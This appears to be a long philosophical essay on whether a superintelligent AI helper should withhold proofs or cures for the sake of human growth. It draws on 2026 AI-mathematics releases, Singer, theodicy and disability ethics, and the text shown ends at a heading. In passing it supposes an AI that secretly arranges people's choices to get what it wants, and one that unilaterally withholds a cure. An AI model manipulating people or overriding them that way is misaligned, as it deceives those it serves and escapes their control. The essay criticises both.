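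Mathematicians often value a problem for what they build while trying to solve it, so running out of problems could be a loss to them, whereas most people would be glad to run out of diseases. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote down in the 1630s and Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, has almost no direct use. In a discussion that became Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said the question had led people to whole new systems of numbers. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, thought the proof was better because it required such unexpected connections between fields.

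The best argument for leaving a mathematical problem open is that trying to solve it can produce new theory, and this argument doesn't depend on anyone needing the answer. If a machine had told the mathematicians of 1850 that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, some would have lost interest. Others would have wanted to know why, and a proof they couldn't follow might have given them even more to work on. Nobody can say how much of the later theory would still have been developed.

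Published answers can also start new work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Kontorovich said that within about a week people had used ideas from that solution to settle another question, the sum-product problem. He also noted that mathematicians invent new questions all the time. That doesn't entirely answer Tao, who was worried about good questions, and it can take decades to learn which questions are good.

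### Asking labs not to look, and not to hide

On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it gave few details. A mathematician working on a famous question now had good reason to suspect that OpenAI had the answer, but might have no way to find out.

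OpenAI had approached some mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board, but they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Vakil, Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. The group asked mathematicians how a company should release results like these and received over 600 replies.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first recommends that AI labs stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. It also recommends that any lab that does produce significant results release them as soon as possible and pay for work on understanding the proofs. Mathematicians would lead that work, and independent nonprofit institutions would distribute the money.

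OpenAI published its results on October 6. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems the company gave the model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that OpenAI had drawn on AGMAI's advice, but the company followed only some of it.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
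|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Defended further testing as a way to build better tools for scientists |
| Release results as soon as possible | Published hundreds of results 15 days after announcing more than 100 |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and continued to look for alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
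| Report how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve | Published figures on how many problems it had tried |
| Provide funding for human understanding through independent institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The figure of ten comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). They also found that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete, computer-checked proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

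Reactions were mixed, as the title of The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) suggests. The Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had launched the month before, rejected the whole release. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) says, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," and describes the publication of over 700 files at once as a demonstration of power.

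AGMAI's two main requests seem to conflict. It is odd to ask labs to stop producing answers that are good enough to publish at once, and if open problems are worth protecting, a lab could protect them by withholding its answers.

The requests are consistent because not looking for an answer is different from hiding one. Suppose Lena has spent three years on a conjecture. If no lab has tried it, the conjecture is still open, and she will be the first to prove it if she succeeds. If a lab has a proof and keeps it secret, she may spend three more years finding something it could have emailed to her. Publishing the proof takes her problem away, but it saves her those years and gives her a proof to learn from. She could therefore reasonably wish the lab had never looked but, since it did, want to see the proof today.

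Yuen, a quantum computing researcher, was in a position like Lena's. In 2016 he proved a weaker version of a result about quantum games and left the stronger one open. It became one of his favourite problems, and he always meant to return to it, but an OpenAI model proved it first. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that he was gratified to see the proof start where his own paper had stopped, though he would need time to digest it. He had tried the problem on an earlier OpenAI model a month before, so he evidently wanted the answer as well as the pleasure of finding it. His reaction may not be typical, since he is only one person and had already published a substantial part of the solution.

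The October figures also show that an untested problem is usually open rather than staged. Solutions cost little to produce. OpenAI reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that ten earlier ones took about $2,000 of computing in total, and Leech and colleagues roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 for each of the October results. (Neither figure includes the cost of creating the model.) But the model produced results on only 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and OpenAI counted 63% of those as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. The company therefore couldn't have known that the model would solve a given conjecture before testing it.

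A superintelligence would have much less use for this distinction. If it knows that it could find a cure in a second, it knows that it is leaving the disease in place even if it never looks. It could truthfully tell Ruth that it had no cure, but if she asked whether it could find one, the truthful answer would be yes. Daniel could be the first to discover the cure if the superintelligence hadn't looked for it, but not if it had found the cure and hidden it. For Ruth, the two policies are equally bad.

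When AGMAI asked labs to stop testing, it was objecting to their use of models that nobody else could use, not to all use of machines in mathematics. If every mathematician had the same model, that objection would no longer apply, although good problems could run out even faster.

### A proof that physicists held back

On October 26 OpenAI announced three more discoveries and tried a different way of releasing them. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and advise on each release. One was a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use theories of this kind to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but nobody had shown that the mathematics behind them was sound. The physicists who shepherded this result decided to check it before releasing it.

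AGMAI promptly objected to a delay of this sort, arguing that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the group's objection on the social network Mathstodon on October 27. OpenAI had said it was waiting for a computer-checked version of the proof and now said it had one, so AGMAI saw "no scientific reason" to wait any longer. The timing suggests that the group meant the Yang–Mills proof.

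On November 3, the physicists were still checking that the computer-checked theorem used the standard definitions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they hoped to release the proof the following week. Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that it proves what the announcement says. The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and also found that the proof didn't properly credit earlier work.

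They concluded that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, but that the group that applies such a policy shouldn't set it. They would suspend the delays until physicists had discussed the matter openly. On November 25 they released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed.

These physicists withheld an answer, but they weren't turning the problem into an exercise. Everyone knew the proof existed and roughly why the committee was holding it, and nobody hoped other physicists would prove the theorem again for their own good. A superintelligence could justify a similar delay while it checked that a cure was safe. The physicists' principle about who should set the policy would be harder for it to follow, because if it decided alone to withhold a cure, it would both set the policy and apply it.

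### How far mathematics resembles medicine

The helpers in this dispute were competing companies. If OpenAI had kept a proof quiet, Anthropic or another rival might have found and published it, so OpenAI's choice was rarely the only reason a problem remained open. They also had products to sell. Kontorovich thought the companies valued theorems mainly as marketing, and much of the anger in September and October concerned poor citations, closed models and publicity. A well-meaning superintelligence with no rivals might give mathematicians none of these reasons to complain, so it is hard to tell how many would still object to its answers.

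Mathematicians can also still follow many of the proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in the October release, and that human experts have since worked through the proof. The hypothesis is a weaker relative of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. As long as people can follow such proofs, they have real work left after a machine publishes an answer.

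Mathematicians may not always be able to understand a proof. In November Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, posted a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis as computer code. The headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the code unreadable to humans. Mathematicians had already produced a proof that was too much for any one person without AI, though. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine no human had fully understood it. When the company Axiom Math recently used AI to turn it into a form that a computer could check, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

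The people who want a theorem are mostly the people who want to prove it. When mathematicians ask a lab not to look for a proof, they are giving up something they would have used themselves, so they can decide whether doing the search is worth the wait. Even then they don't all agree, and AGMAI claimed only a "clear plurality" for its recommendations. In medicine, researchers could keep the search for themselves while patients waited for the results.

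## How much harm a helper may allow for the sake of growth

Patients who have to wait for human researchers to find a cure may die before one is found. Good parents also let their children come to some harm so that they learn, but the harm is far less serious than death. A father teaching his daughter to ride a bicycle lets go of the saddle, knowing she will probably fall. He does it in a park, and he would grab her if she wobbled towards a road.

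Good parents who allow a harm like this usually keep within four limits:

1. The harm is small. A grazed knee hurts for an afternoon.
2. It is reversible. The knee heals.
3. It falls on the person who learns. The girl who hits the grass is the one who will brake sooner next time.
4. The lesson is worth more than the harm. She may ride for the next sixty years.

These limits apply to the harm a parent should expect, since nobody can rule out a freak accident. Some children die on bicycles every year, and their parents weren't necessarily wrong to let them ride. But a father should still give his daughter a helmet, because she learns just as much with one on.

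### Malaria by a parent's standards

The World Health Organization's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, or about 1,670 a day, slightly more than the year before. Africa had 95% of the deaths, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026), and most of the dead were young children.

Malaria differs from Ruth's motor neurone disease because doctors can already prevent and cure it. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) credits newer nets, vaccines and other tools with preventing about a million deaths in 2024. People still die because these tools don't reach everyone, donors are cutting their funding, and resistance to drugs and insecticides is growing. A superintelligence couldn't end all of that by publishing a formula. But suppose it could design a cheap vaccine that would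 prevent half the deaths, but withheld the design for twenty years so that people could develop one themselves. At the 2024 rate, 6.1 million people would die whom the vaccine would have saved.

Malaria can kill a child, and some children who survive severe cases have brain damage for life. These harms are neither small nor reversible, and the harms of poverty often aren't either. A girl who goes hungry for her first two years may never fully catch up in height or at school, however well she eats afterwards.

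The harm would also fall on the wrong people, since most of those who died would be toddlers and most of those who learned something would be adult scientists. The parenting analogy doesn't support treating humanity as a single learner that suffers the loss and gains the skill, because parents don't think about their families this way. If a mother left a window unlatched so that her ten-year-old would learn to look after the baby, and the baby fell out, she couldn't defend herself by saying that the family had learned from it.

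Averaging the risk over everyone makes it look more acceptable. Malaria kills about one person in 13,000 worldwide each year, which is similar to the risk people take by driving. But hardly anyone faces that average risk. The annual risk is roughly 1 in 2,000 in WHO's African region and 1 in 230,000 elsewhere.

The lesson would have to be worth 6.1 million lives. The superintelligence may vanish one day, and people who had designed their own vaccine would then be better at medicine. If the chance of that is 1 in 100, their extra skill would have to save 610 million lives after it vanished to make up for the deaths. Researchers could also practise without leaving anyone untreated, the equivalent of the helmet.

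### The child in the pond

By late 1971, civil war and a cyclone had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into destitute refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to do much more for them. He compared their position to walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. You ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a child's life. His principle is that if you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it.

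People who resist Singer's conclusion mostly object that it demands too much. Rescuing one drowning child ruins only a pair of trousers, but there is always another child to rescue. On a strict reading, people should keep giving until giving more would hurt them as much as it would benefit the people they help. Human helpers can object that they are tired or poor, or that their own children need the money. A superintelligence makes no such sacrifice when it publishes a cure, and it remains just as able to publish the next one. It therefore has a duty to publish even if Singer's most demanding conclusions are wrong, because the duty of easy rescue requires saving a life when doing so takes very little sacrifice.

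The superintelligence couldn't excuse its silence by saying that human researchers were also working on the problem. Singer denies that you owe a drowning child less because other people are standing around the pond doing nothing, but he does think it matters what they have done or can be expected to do. If a human laboratory were going to publish the same vaccine tomorrow, the superintelligence would do little harm by staying quiet. If the laboratory were twenty years away, the superintelligence would be letting people die while humans learned how to save them.

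A helper that loses nothing by rescuing someone can still argue that the rescue would deprive other people of something. Singer's phrase "comparable moral importance" allows this argument, because it covers failing to promote a good as significant as the harm. Growth might be such a good. When a swimming teacher lets a boy swallow some water, the boy swims better afterwards. But a boy who drowns learns nothing, so a helper could weigh only other people's growth against his death, and few people would think a lesson for the onlookers was comparable in importance to his life.

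Singer also offers a weaker principle, which requires people to prevent very bad things only if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This would make it easier to excuse the superintelligence, because the onlookers' lesson surely has some moral significance. But most people already accept a stronger principle when a rescue is easy. Nearly everyone thinks you should save a child even if that means breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, though the promise has some moral significance too.

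### Killing and letting die

The superintelligence could also point out that it didn't give anyone malaria. Many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. On this view, pushing a child into a pond is worse than failing to pull him out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds his own cousin already unconscious under the water, and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought Jones was just as bad as Smith, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Frances Kamm doubts that the two are equal. She thinks that if killing either man would bring his cousin back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

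Warren Quinn thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm affects how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. The police need less justification than your neighbours to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Similarly, a helper needs a weaker reason to let people die than to kill them, but it still needs one. People judge parents who let their children starve almost as harshly as parents who kill them.

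The distinction matters most when the only way to save people is to harm someone else. It helps explain why a surgeon may not kill one healthy man and use his organs to save five patients. Publishing a vaccine doesn't require harming anyone.

It can also be hard to tell whether a superintelligence is causing harm or only allowing it. One test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. Malaria would have, so the superintelligence seems only to allow it. But suppose governments close their malaria laboratories because they expect the superintelligence to deal with the disease, and it doesn't. Some people then die who would have lived if it had never been built, so by this test it caused their deaths.

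An example from Shelly Kagan counts against the test. A young prince squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses and the prince starves. If the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and lived, yet the king only let him die. The superintelligence may also only let people die, but it has left them worse off than they would have been without it, and it could have prevented this by warning governments to keep the laboratories open.

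### Suffering as a school

Philosophers of religion argued about a permanently superior helper long before anyone worried about computers. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could end malaria without effort, and people would never catch up with him. A theodicy is an explanation of why such a God would allow suffering.

In the 1960s, the British philosopher John Hick proposed one of the best-known theodicies, which holds that God made the world for "soul-making", in which people who begin unfinished develop their characters by facing real difficulties. In an extract reprinted in Peped's *John Hick on soul-making* (2012), he accuses sceptics of thinking about the world as if God were building a cage for a pet and ought to make it as comfortable as possible.

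To support this, Hick imagines a world without the possibility of pain. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a climber who falls floats to the ground, and a bank that loses a million dollars to robbers finds another million in the safe. Nobody needs to work, because being idle does no harm. Nobody can be brave, because there is no danger. Generosity is impossible too, since nobody needs anything. Nor can there be any science, because gravity has to switch off whenever someone falls.

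Hick's argument has some force against a superintelligence that catches every falling climber, but much less against one that publishes a vaccine. A vaccine works through the ordinary laws of nature and leaves other dangers in place. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out, and people still have plenty of occasions for courage. Hick also admits that he can't show that every pain serves a good purpose. He argues only that a world for soul-making needs some real dangers, and would need others if it lacked ours, which isn't a reason to keep any particular danger, such as malaria.

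A child who dies at two has hardly begun to develop a character, so Hick's justification for allowing her death depends on an afterlife. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* (1966), he argues that this development, which he calls soul-making, continues after death and ends in an everlasting good that justifies any finite amount of suffering along the way. If even one life were finally wasted, he writes, God would be either less than perfectly loving or less than fully in control. A superintelligence can't offer an afterlife, so by Hick's own standard it would fail a two-year-old if it could save her but let her die.

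Other theodicies rely on God's authority. Richard Swinburne argues that God may let some people suffer for the benefit of others because he gave them life and much else, and that parents have a little of the same right. This would relax the requirement that the harm fall on the person who learns. But a superintelligence didn't create humans, and helping people a great deal doesn't seem to earn it such a right, just as a doctor who has saved a patient's life twice may not let the patient die the third time so that her students can learn something.

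### Reasons that people can't see

Some believers don't try to say why God allows suffering. William Rowe argued in 1979 that some suffering is probably pointless, using the example of a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and dies after five days in agony. Nobody can think of a good that an all-powerful being could obtain only by allowing this. Stephen Wykstra replied in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering* (1984) that we shouldn't expect to be able to, a position philosophers call sceptical theism. If you look into a garage and see no dog, there is probably no dog, but there could still be fleas. Wykstra compared God's wisdom and ours to those of a parent and a month-old baby, who can't understand most of the reasons for the pains her parents let her suffer.

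If a superintelligence kept quiet about a cure, people likewise couldn't be sure that it had no good reason. But this doesn't help anyone decide whether it should keep quiet, because there might equally be a reason for publishing that nobody can think of. Silence from a machine that didn't care about people would also look the same.

Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, thought the comparison with parents worked against Wykstra. Loving parents may have to leave a sick child in hospital with strangers and nasty medicine, for reasons he can't understand, but they comfort him however they can and keep assuring him of their love. Yet many people, including victims of the Holocaust, have suffered horribly without any sense that God was with them.

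Rowe also denied that a good God's reasons would necessarily be hidden. He thought that if people's suffering led to something good for them, they would normally recognize the good when it arrived. Wykstra could say that it arrives only in another life, but Rowe objected that this adds another religious belief to the belief that God exists. The objection applies more strongly to a superintelligence, since any good it brought about would have to happen in this world.

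Parents also explain what they can. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) gives the example of a four-year-old who needs chemotherapy. She can't follow the biology, but her parents would still try to tell her why the treatment has to hurt. Wykstra answered that the wiser, better and more able parents are, the further ahead they plan and the harder it is for a child to see their purposes, so God's purposes might be extremely hard to see.

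Trent Dougherty, who believes in God, rejected this answer in *Reconsidering the parent analogy* (2012). He argues that a purpose isn't hard to understand just because it lies far in the future, since a child can grasp that her parents are saving for university. He also argues that the qualities that make a parent better at planning make that parent more eager and better able to explain the plan. Dougherty adds that an all-powerful God needn't have made people too limited to understand him. This last point doesn't apply to a superintelligence, because it didn't create humans. His point about explaining does apply, because a machine that can outthink every doctor should also be very good at putting things simply.

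Rowe may have been too generous to parents. In *Sleep Training, Day Care, and Swim Lessons*, Morris offers three cases in which she thinks a loving parent does let a child feel abandoned during suffering that seems pointless. A baby left to cry so that she learns to sleep may well feel this way. *The “Loving Parent” analogy* (2017) objects instead that nobody, not even God, could love every person to the greatest possible degree, so some sufferers might not feel his presence. But a helper doesn't need boundless love to answer a patient's questions, and Morris's three cases all stay within the ordinary limits on what a parent may allow. In sleep training, for example, the crying lasts a few nights, and the baby who cries is the one who learns to sleep.

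Company and explanation can make a justified harm easier to bear, but they can't justify it. Parents sit beside a child's hospital bed because they can't cure the child. If a superintelligence could cure Ruth but instead kept her company while she died, gently explaining that Daniel needed more time, she could reasonably ask it to cure her.

### Emergencies and everything else

One compromise is to give emergency aid and leave the rest to people, which is roughly what Yudkowsky guessed humanity would want. Human helpers have good reasons to treat emergencies differently. Emergencies are rare, so responding to them takes limited resources. The victims have no time to help themselves, and the relief can stop once the emergency is over.

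Cost matters much less to a superintelligence, and whether people have time depends on which people we consider. Humanity has lived with malaria for thousands of years, but a woman with a severe case may die within two days. Singer noticed the same problem in 1971, when he wrote that people in many parts of the world were dying of malnutrition without any special emergency. Their deaths were as serious as those in the East Bengal emergency.

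Ageing makes the compromise of intervening only in emergencies look especially arbitrary. Ageing contributes to around 100,000 deaths a day, which is most of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, but people don't usually call it an emergency. A superintelligence that followed the compromise would rescue a town of 10,000 people from a volcano and, on the same day, leave ten times as many to die of heart disease, dementia and other conditions that come with age.

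There are better reasons to be careful about ending ageing altogether. Pension systems would collapse, some places might become very crowded, and dictators could stay in power for centuries. A superintelligence might therefore give governments time to prepare, or start with treatments for particular diseases. It could then say that it was waiting to prevent these other harms, not leaving old people to die because their deaths were good for human character.

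Research is harder to classify, because its benefits may be years away. The malaria parasite hides from the immune system by changing the proteins it puts on the surface of infected blood cells. Suppose a biologist called Amara has spent ten years looking for a weak point in this disguise, and the superintelligence knows where it is. Publishing the answer has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing forward, by one year, a vaccine that prevents half of malaria deaths. On average, this would save about 30,000 lives. The compromise would leave the question to Amara because a question about proteins doesn't sound like an emergency, but a parent's limits would not allow this, because the expected harm is enormous and other people would suffer it.

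The superintelligence could perhaps publish the vaccine and leave Amara to discover why it works. People had similarly been taking aspirin for more than seventy years when John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Patients benefited in the meantime, and his discovery still won him a Nobel Prize. But if doctors needed the explanation to keep the vaccine working as the parasite evolved, withholding that explanation would lead to deaths too.

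Now suppose the superintelligence knows whether White can always force a win at chess. Nobody will die for lack of the answer. Curious people will have to wait, and some will never find out, but that is a small loss, and much of it falls on those who enjoy looking for the answer. A parent's limits would allow the helper to keep quiet, at least until somebody asked, but not to lie. The problem would still be staged, because the helper already has the answer.

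A problem that seems purely intellectual can turn out to have practical uses. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy was pleased that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, but it later became the basis of much of the encryption that protects bank payments and military messages. A superintelligence could probably foresee such uses better than Hardy did. If it saw that an answer would save lives, it should treat the problem like Amara's.

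### When relief becomes a way of life

Ellerman makes the best argument against relieving every harm. Short-term relief rests on the assumption that the victims didn't cause the disaster. If the relief continues for years, he argues, that assumption becomes less and less true, because aid that people get only while they are in need starts to reward them for staying in need. He quotes the writer Jane Jacobs, who complained that World Bank loans for basic necessities had turned countries into "vast charity wards".

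This objection applies much more strongly to some kinds of relief than to others. If a vaccine helps wipe out malaria, nobody will need the vaccine any more. But if a superintelligence sent a shipload of free grain to a poor region every autumn, local farmers might be unable to sell their crops, and some would stop planting. The region would then need the next shipload more than it had needed the first.

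A superintelligence could follow Ellerman's advice about limiting relief by sending grain for two years while it helped farmers develop hardier seed and store more of each harvest. It could buy the grain from nearby farmers so that they still had a reason to plant. A human agency may have to stop after the second year because it has run out of money, but a superintelligence would rarely face that limit. If the harvest failed again in the third year, it should send more grain, because people need to survive in order to learn to farm.

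## Relationships in which the stronger party never hands over

Sesha Kittay loves music, baths and good food. She can't speak or read, and she needs help to walk, wash and dress. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (Kittay, 2011), her mother, the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, wrote that Sesha, then 40, could still grow and develop, but that her total dependence would almost certainly not change much. The people who care for Sesha are therefore not doing it so that she can one day look after herself.

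The people who help Sesha aren't working towards a handover, so her care may be a better model for a permanently superior helper than an ordinary childhood. People also stay in charge of domesticated animals for as long as the animals live. Colonial rulers often stayed in charge for generations, though many promised to leave.

### Care that doesn't aim at independence

Kittay's book *Love's Labor* (1999) grew out of Sesha's care. *Loves Labor revisited* (Kittay, 2002) summarizes the book's argument that dependency is "not exceptional but integral to human life". Everyone needs care as a baby, and most people need it again when they are ill or old. Kittay therefore thinks a society should organize itself so that dependent people and their carers can both live well, instead of treating dependence as a failure.

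On this view, Sesha's need justifies the help, and the help aims at her flourishing. A tutor who had to give the same lesson every day for forty years would have failed, but Sesha's care has succeeded if she enjoys her bath on Tuesday, even though she will need the same help on Wednesday.

Many disabled people put more weight on independence than Kittay does, but they don't always mean managing without help. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, said that independence meant making one's own decisions. A woman who can't use her hands can still decide what to wear and when to go to bed, and an assistant can dress her and help her into bed. Kittay objects that this definition leaves out people like Sesha, who have great difficulty making choices. But the definition fits most people's position beside a superintelligence fairly well. Ruth, for example, can decide that she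 wants a cure for motor neurone disease even though she can't make one.

Kittay looks for protection mainly in the quality of the relationship. She wants carers to be attentive and respectful, and says that help isn't care unless the person can take it up. She also quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who complained that moral theories rely on the pretence that people are equals and so leave out the question of how to treat "our superiors or our inferiors in power".

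A good relationship protects Sesha only while her carers are good. Kittay acknowledges that carers control intimate details of a person's life and can become oppressive. *Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) objects that Kittay's approach leaves care in a private sphere outside politics, and proposes starting from the disabled person's membership of the political community. A member has claims that don't depend on anyone's kindness. If a carer leaves Sesha lying in dirty sheets, someone can complain to an official who has never met her.

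### Helping someone to decide

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, is an attempt to turn this idea into law. Article 12 gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else and requires governments to provide any support disabled people need to use it. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and act on them, for example by signing a lease. It is different from mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions and varies a great deal.

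Suppose a man with Down's syndrome wants to rent a flat. Under many guardianship laws, a guardian decides whether he may. In supported decision-making, a friend he has chosen explains the lease in simple words and goes with him to the bank, but the man signs the lease himself.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says in *General comment No. 1* (2014) that supporters must follow the person's "will and preferences", not their own view of his best interests. If they can't discover what he wants after a serious effort, they must act on their best interpretation of it. The committee also says he can refuse support, end it or change his supporter at any time. Other people must have a way to challenge a supporter who isn't following his wishes, and governments must guard against threats, deception and manipulation while respecting his right to take risks and make mistakes.

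The committee wants support to build people's skills so that they can manage with less of it later, but only "if they so wish". The recipient may therefore choose a handover, but the helper can't use it to justify withholding support the recipient wants now.

### Whether anyone may decide for someone else

The committee also says that governments must abolish substituted decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person. The original text of *General comment No. 1* listed three marks of such a system: it removes a person's legal capacity, it lets others appoint a decision-maker against the person's will, and it bases decisions on the person's objective best interests. In a 2018 correction, the committee changed "and" to "or", so any one of the three is enough.

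*Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* (Craigie, Bach and colleagues, 2019) records a debate about this at King's College London. Sándor Gurbai defended the committee, arguing that testing people's mental capacity is discriminatory. If restricting people who decide badly were an accepted way to protect adults, he said, governments would restrict everyone who decides badly, but in practice they restrict disabled people. Arlene Kanter would let someone else make decisions only for a person who lacks reasoning ability and has never been able to communicate. Even then, she argued, the decisions should follow what that person's will would be, and the person should keep full legal capacity.

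Scott Kim, a bioethicist, replied that deciding for others is sometimes unavoidable. A delirious patient may believe that her doctors are impostors and that the life-saving drug they offer is fake. If she can't make the decision, someone else has to, even if they call the result an interpretation of her will. Oliver Lewis, a barrister who supports ending guardianship, thought the committee's rule would protect some people but harm others, because it would always put a person's wishes at that moment above their health and happiness.

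Graham Morgan, who has schizophrenia, spoke from experience, as the authorities had just renewed his compulsory treatment order for the ninth year in a row. He would stop taking his medication if given the choice, but he thinks the order probably keeps him alive. He is also sure he would have died if staff had let him leave hospital during an earlier crisis. The order covers only his treatment, and while under it he has bought a house, got divorced and signed a book contract.

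As a compromise for people with profound disabilities, Michael Bach suggested that a person needs to supply only an intention, and that supporters can supply the understanding needed to carry it out. If a woman who doesn't speak calms down whenever she is near the sea, her supporters could treat this as an intention and work out how she might live there. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (Craigie, Alley and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar proposal from Australia, which puts support and substitution on a spectrum. Some decisions made for a person would still count as support, as long as her will and preferences remained at the centre.

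Governments haven't accepted the committee's view either. Australia's *Reservations and Declarations* allow substituted decisions as a last resort, and Canada's *Declaration and reservation made upon ratification* keeps the right to use them with safeguards. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2025) asked Canada to withdraw its reservation. Ireland told the committee in August 2026 that it would keep its own, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026). *Psychiatric Advance Directives* notes that other UN human rights bodies also disagree with abolishing substituted decisions.

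Kim is right that somebody must sometimes decide for another person. An unconscious man can't choose his own surgery, whatever the law calls the choice. The committee's rule is more useful as a standard for whoever decides. Under it, a carer would ask what Sesha enjoys before asking what is good for her.

This exception gives a superintelligence very little room to overrule people, because it depends on what the patient can't do, not on how much better someone else would do it. Doctors may decide for a delirious patient because she can't decide for herself, but no amount of extra medical knowledge would entitle them to decide for a lucid one. Morgan's case is harder, because he can say clearly what he wants. But his order covers one kind of decision, he can appeal against it, and on reflection he thinks it is right. None of these conditions would hold if a superintelligence withheld a cure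 from Ruth.

The comparison with disability care fails because carers are human beings, with constraints and vulnerabilities that a superintelligence may not share. The law applies to carers, so the police can arrest one who steals from Sesha, and a nurse or a neighbour can notice a bruise as easily as the carer can. Carers also know what hunger and pain feel like, and may one day need care themselves.

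Even loving human helpers influence the decisions they support. Demic, van den Breemer and colleagues (2024), in *Care and choice architecture*, interviewed relatives of adults with intellectual disabilities in Norway and found that good support sometimes involved arranging the choices. A sister might hold up two coats instead of opening the whole wardrobe. This can help a brother who would find thirty coats overwhelming, but it also gives her considerable control over what he wears. A superintelligence that could predict people's reactions might arrange every choice so that they picked what it wanted while feeling that they had decided for themselves.

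### Animals that people made dependent

In 2015 rescuers near Canberra caught a stray merino sheep carrying about 40 kilograms of wool. Wild sheep shed their fleeces, but people have bred merinos to grow wool continuously, so a merino needs someone to shear it. If humans left domesticated animals to manage alone, many would suffer or die.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka's book *Zoopolis* (2011) argues that domesticated animals should be citizens of the countries they live in. The law blog post *Citizenship* (2014) quotes two of their reasons: these animals already live in human communities under human government, and domestication has made them dependent on human care. People therefore owe these animals help partly for having created the need. Kymlicka and Donaldson's *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (2014) adds that justice requires more than compassionate care or stewardship,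 which a kind owner can provide without asking what the animal wants.

The idea of "dependent agency" is that someone can express preferences and act on them with the help of a person who knows them well. For example, a dog that pulls towards the river every morning shows its owner which walk it prefers. In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka says that giving animals a political say is a big challenge, but that people already use guardians and trustees for children, future generations and people with cognitive disabilities.

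*Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals* accepts that domesticated animals are citizens, because no consistent rule could include every human regardless of intellect but exclude these animals. It denies that they are political agents, which seems right. A dog can show that it likes the river path, but it can't have a view on whether the council should close the path to build flats. A trustee who votes against the flats on the dog's behalf is using her own judgement about what the dog would lose. Her vote may still be worth having, but how well it protects the dog depends on that judgement.

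Humans would be in a much better position with a superintelligence than dogs are with humans. People can object to a whole policy, not just to a particular walk as a dog might, and they can write down rules and notice when someone breaks them. A superintelligence also wouldn't have bred people to need it, although it could acquire a similar obligation to them if they closed their laboratories because they were relying on it.

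Animals' experience of permanently superior helpers is otherwise discouraging. No country has adopted the proposal in *Zoopolis*, and people kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. Pets are a fairer comparison, since farmers aren't trying to be benevolent helpers. But even people who adore pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Animals have no protector as strong as humans, so they get only the protection humans choose to give, and affection hasn't always been enough to prevent harm.

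### Rulers who promised to leave

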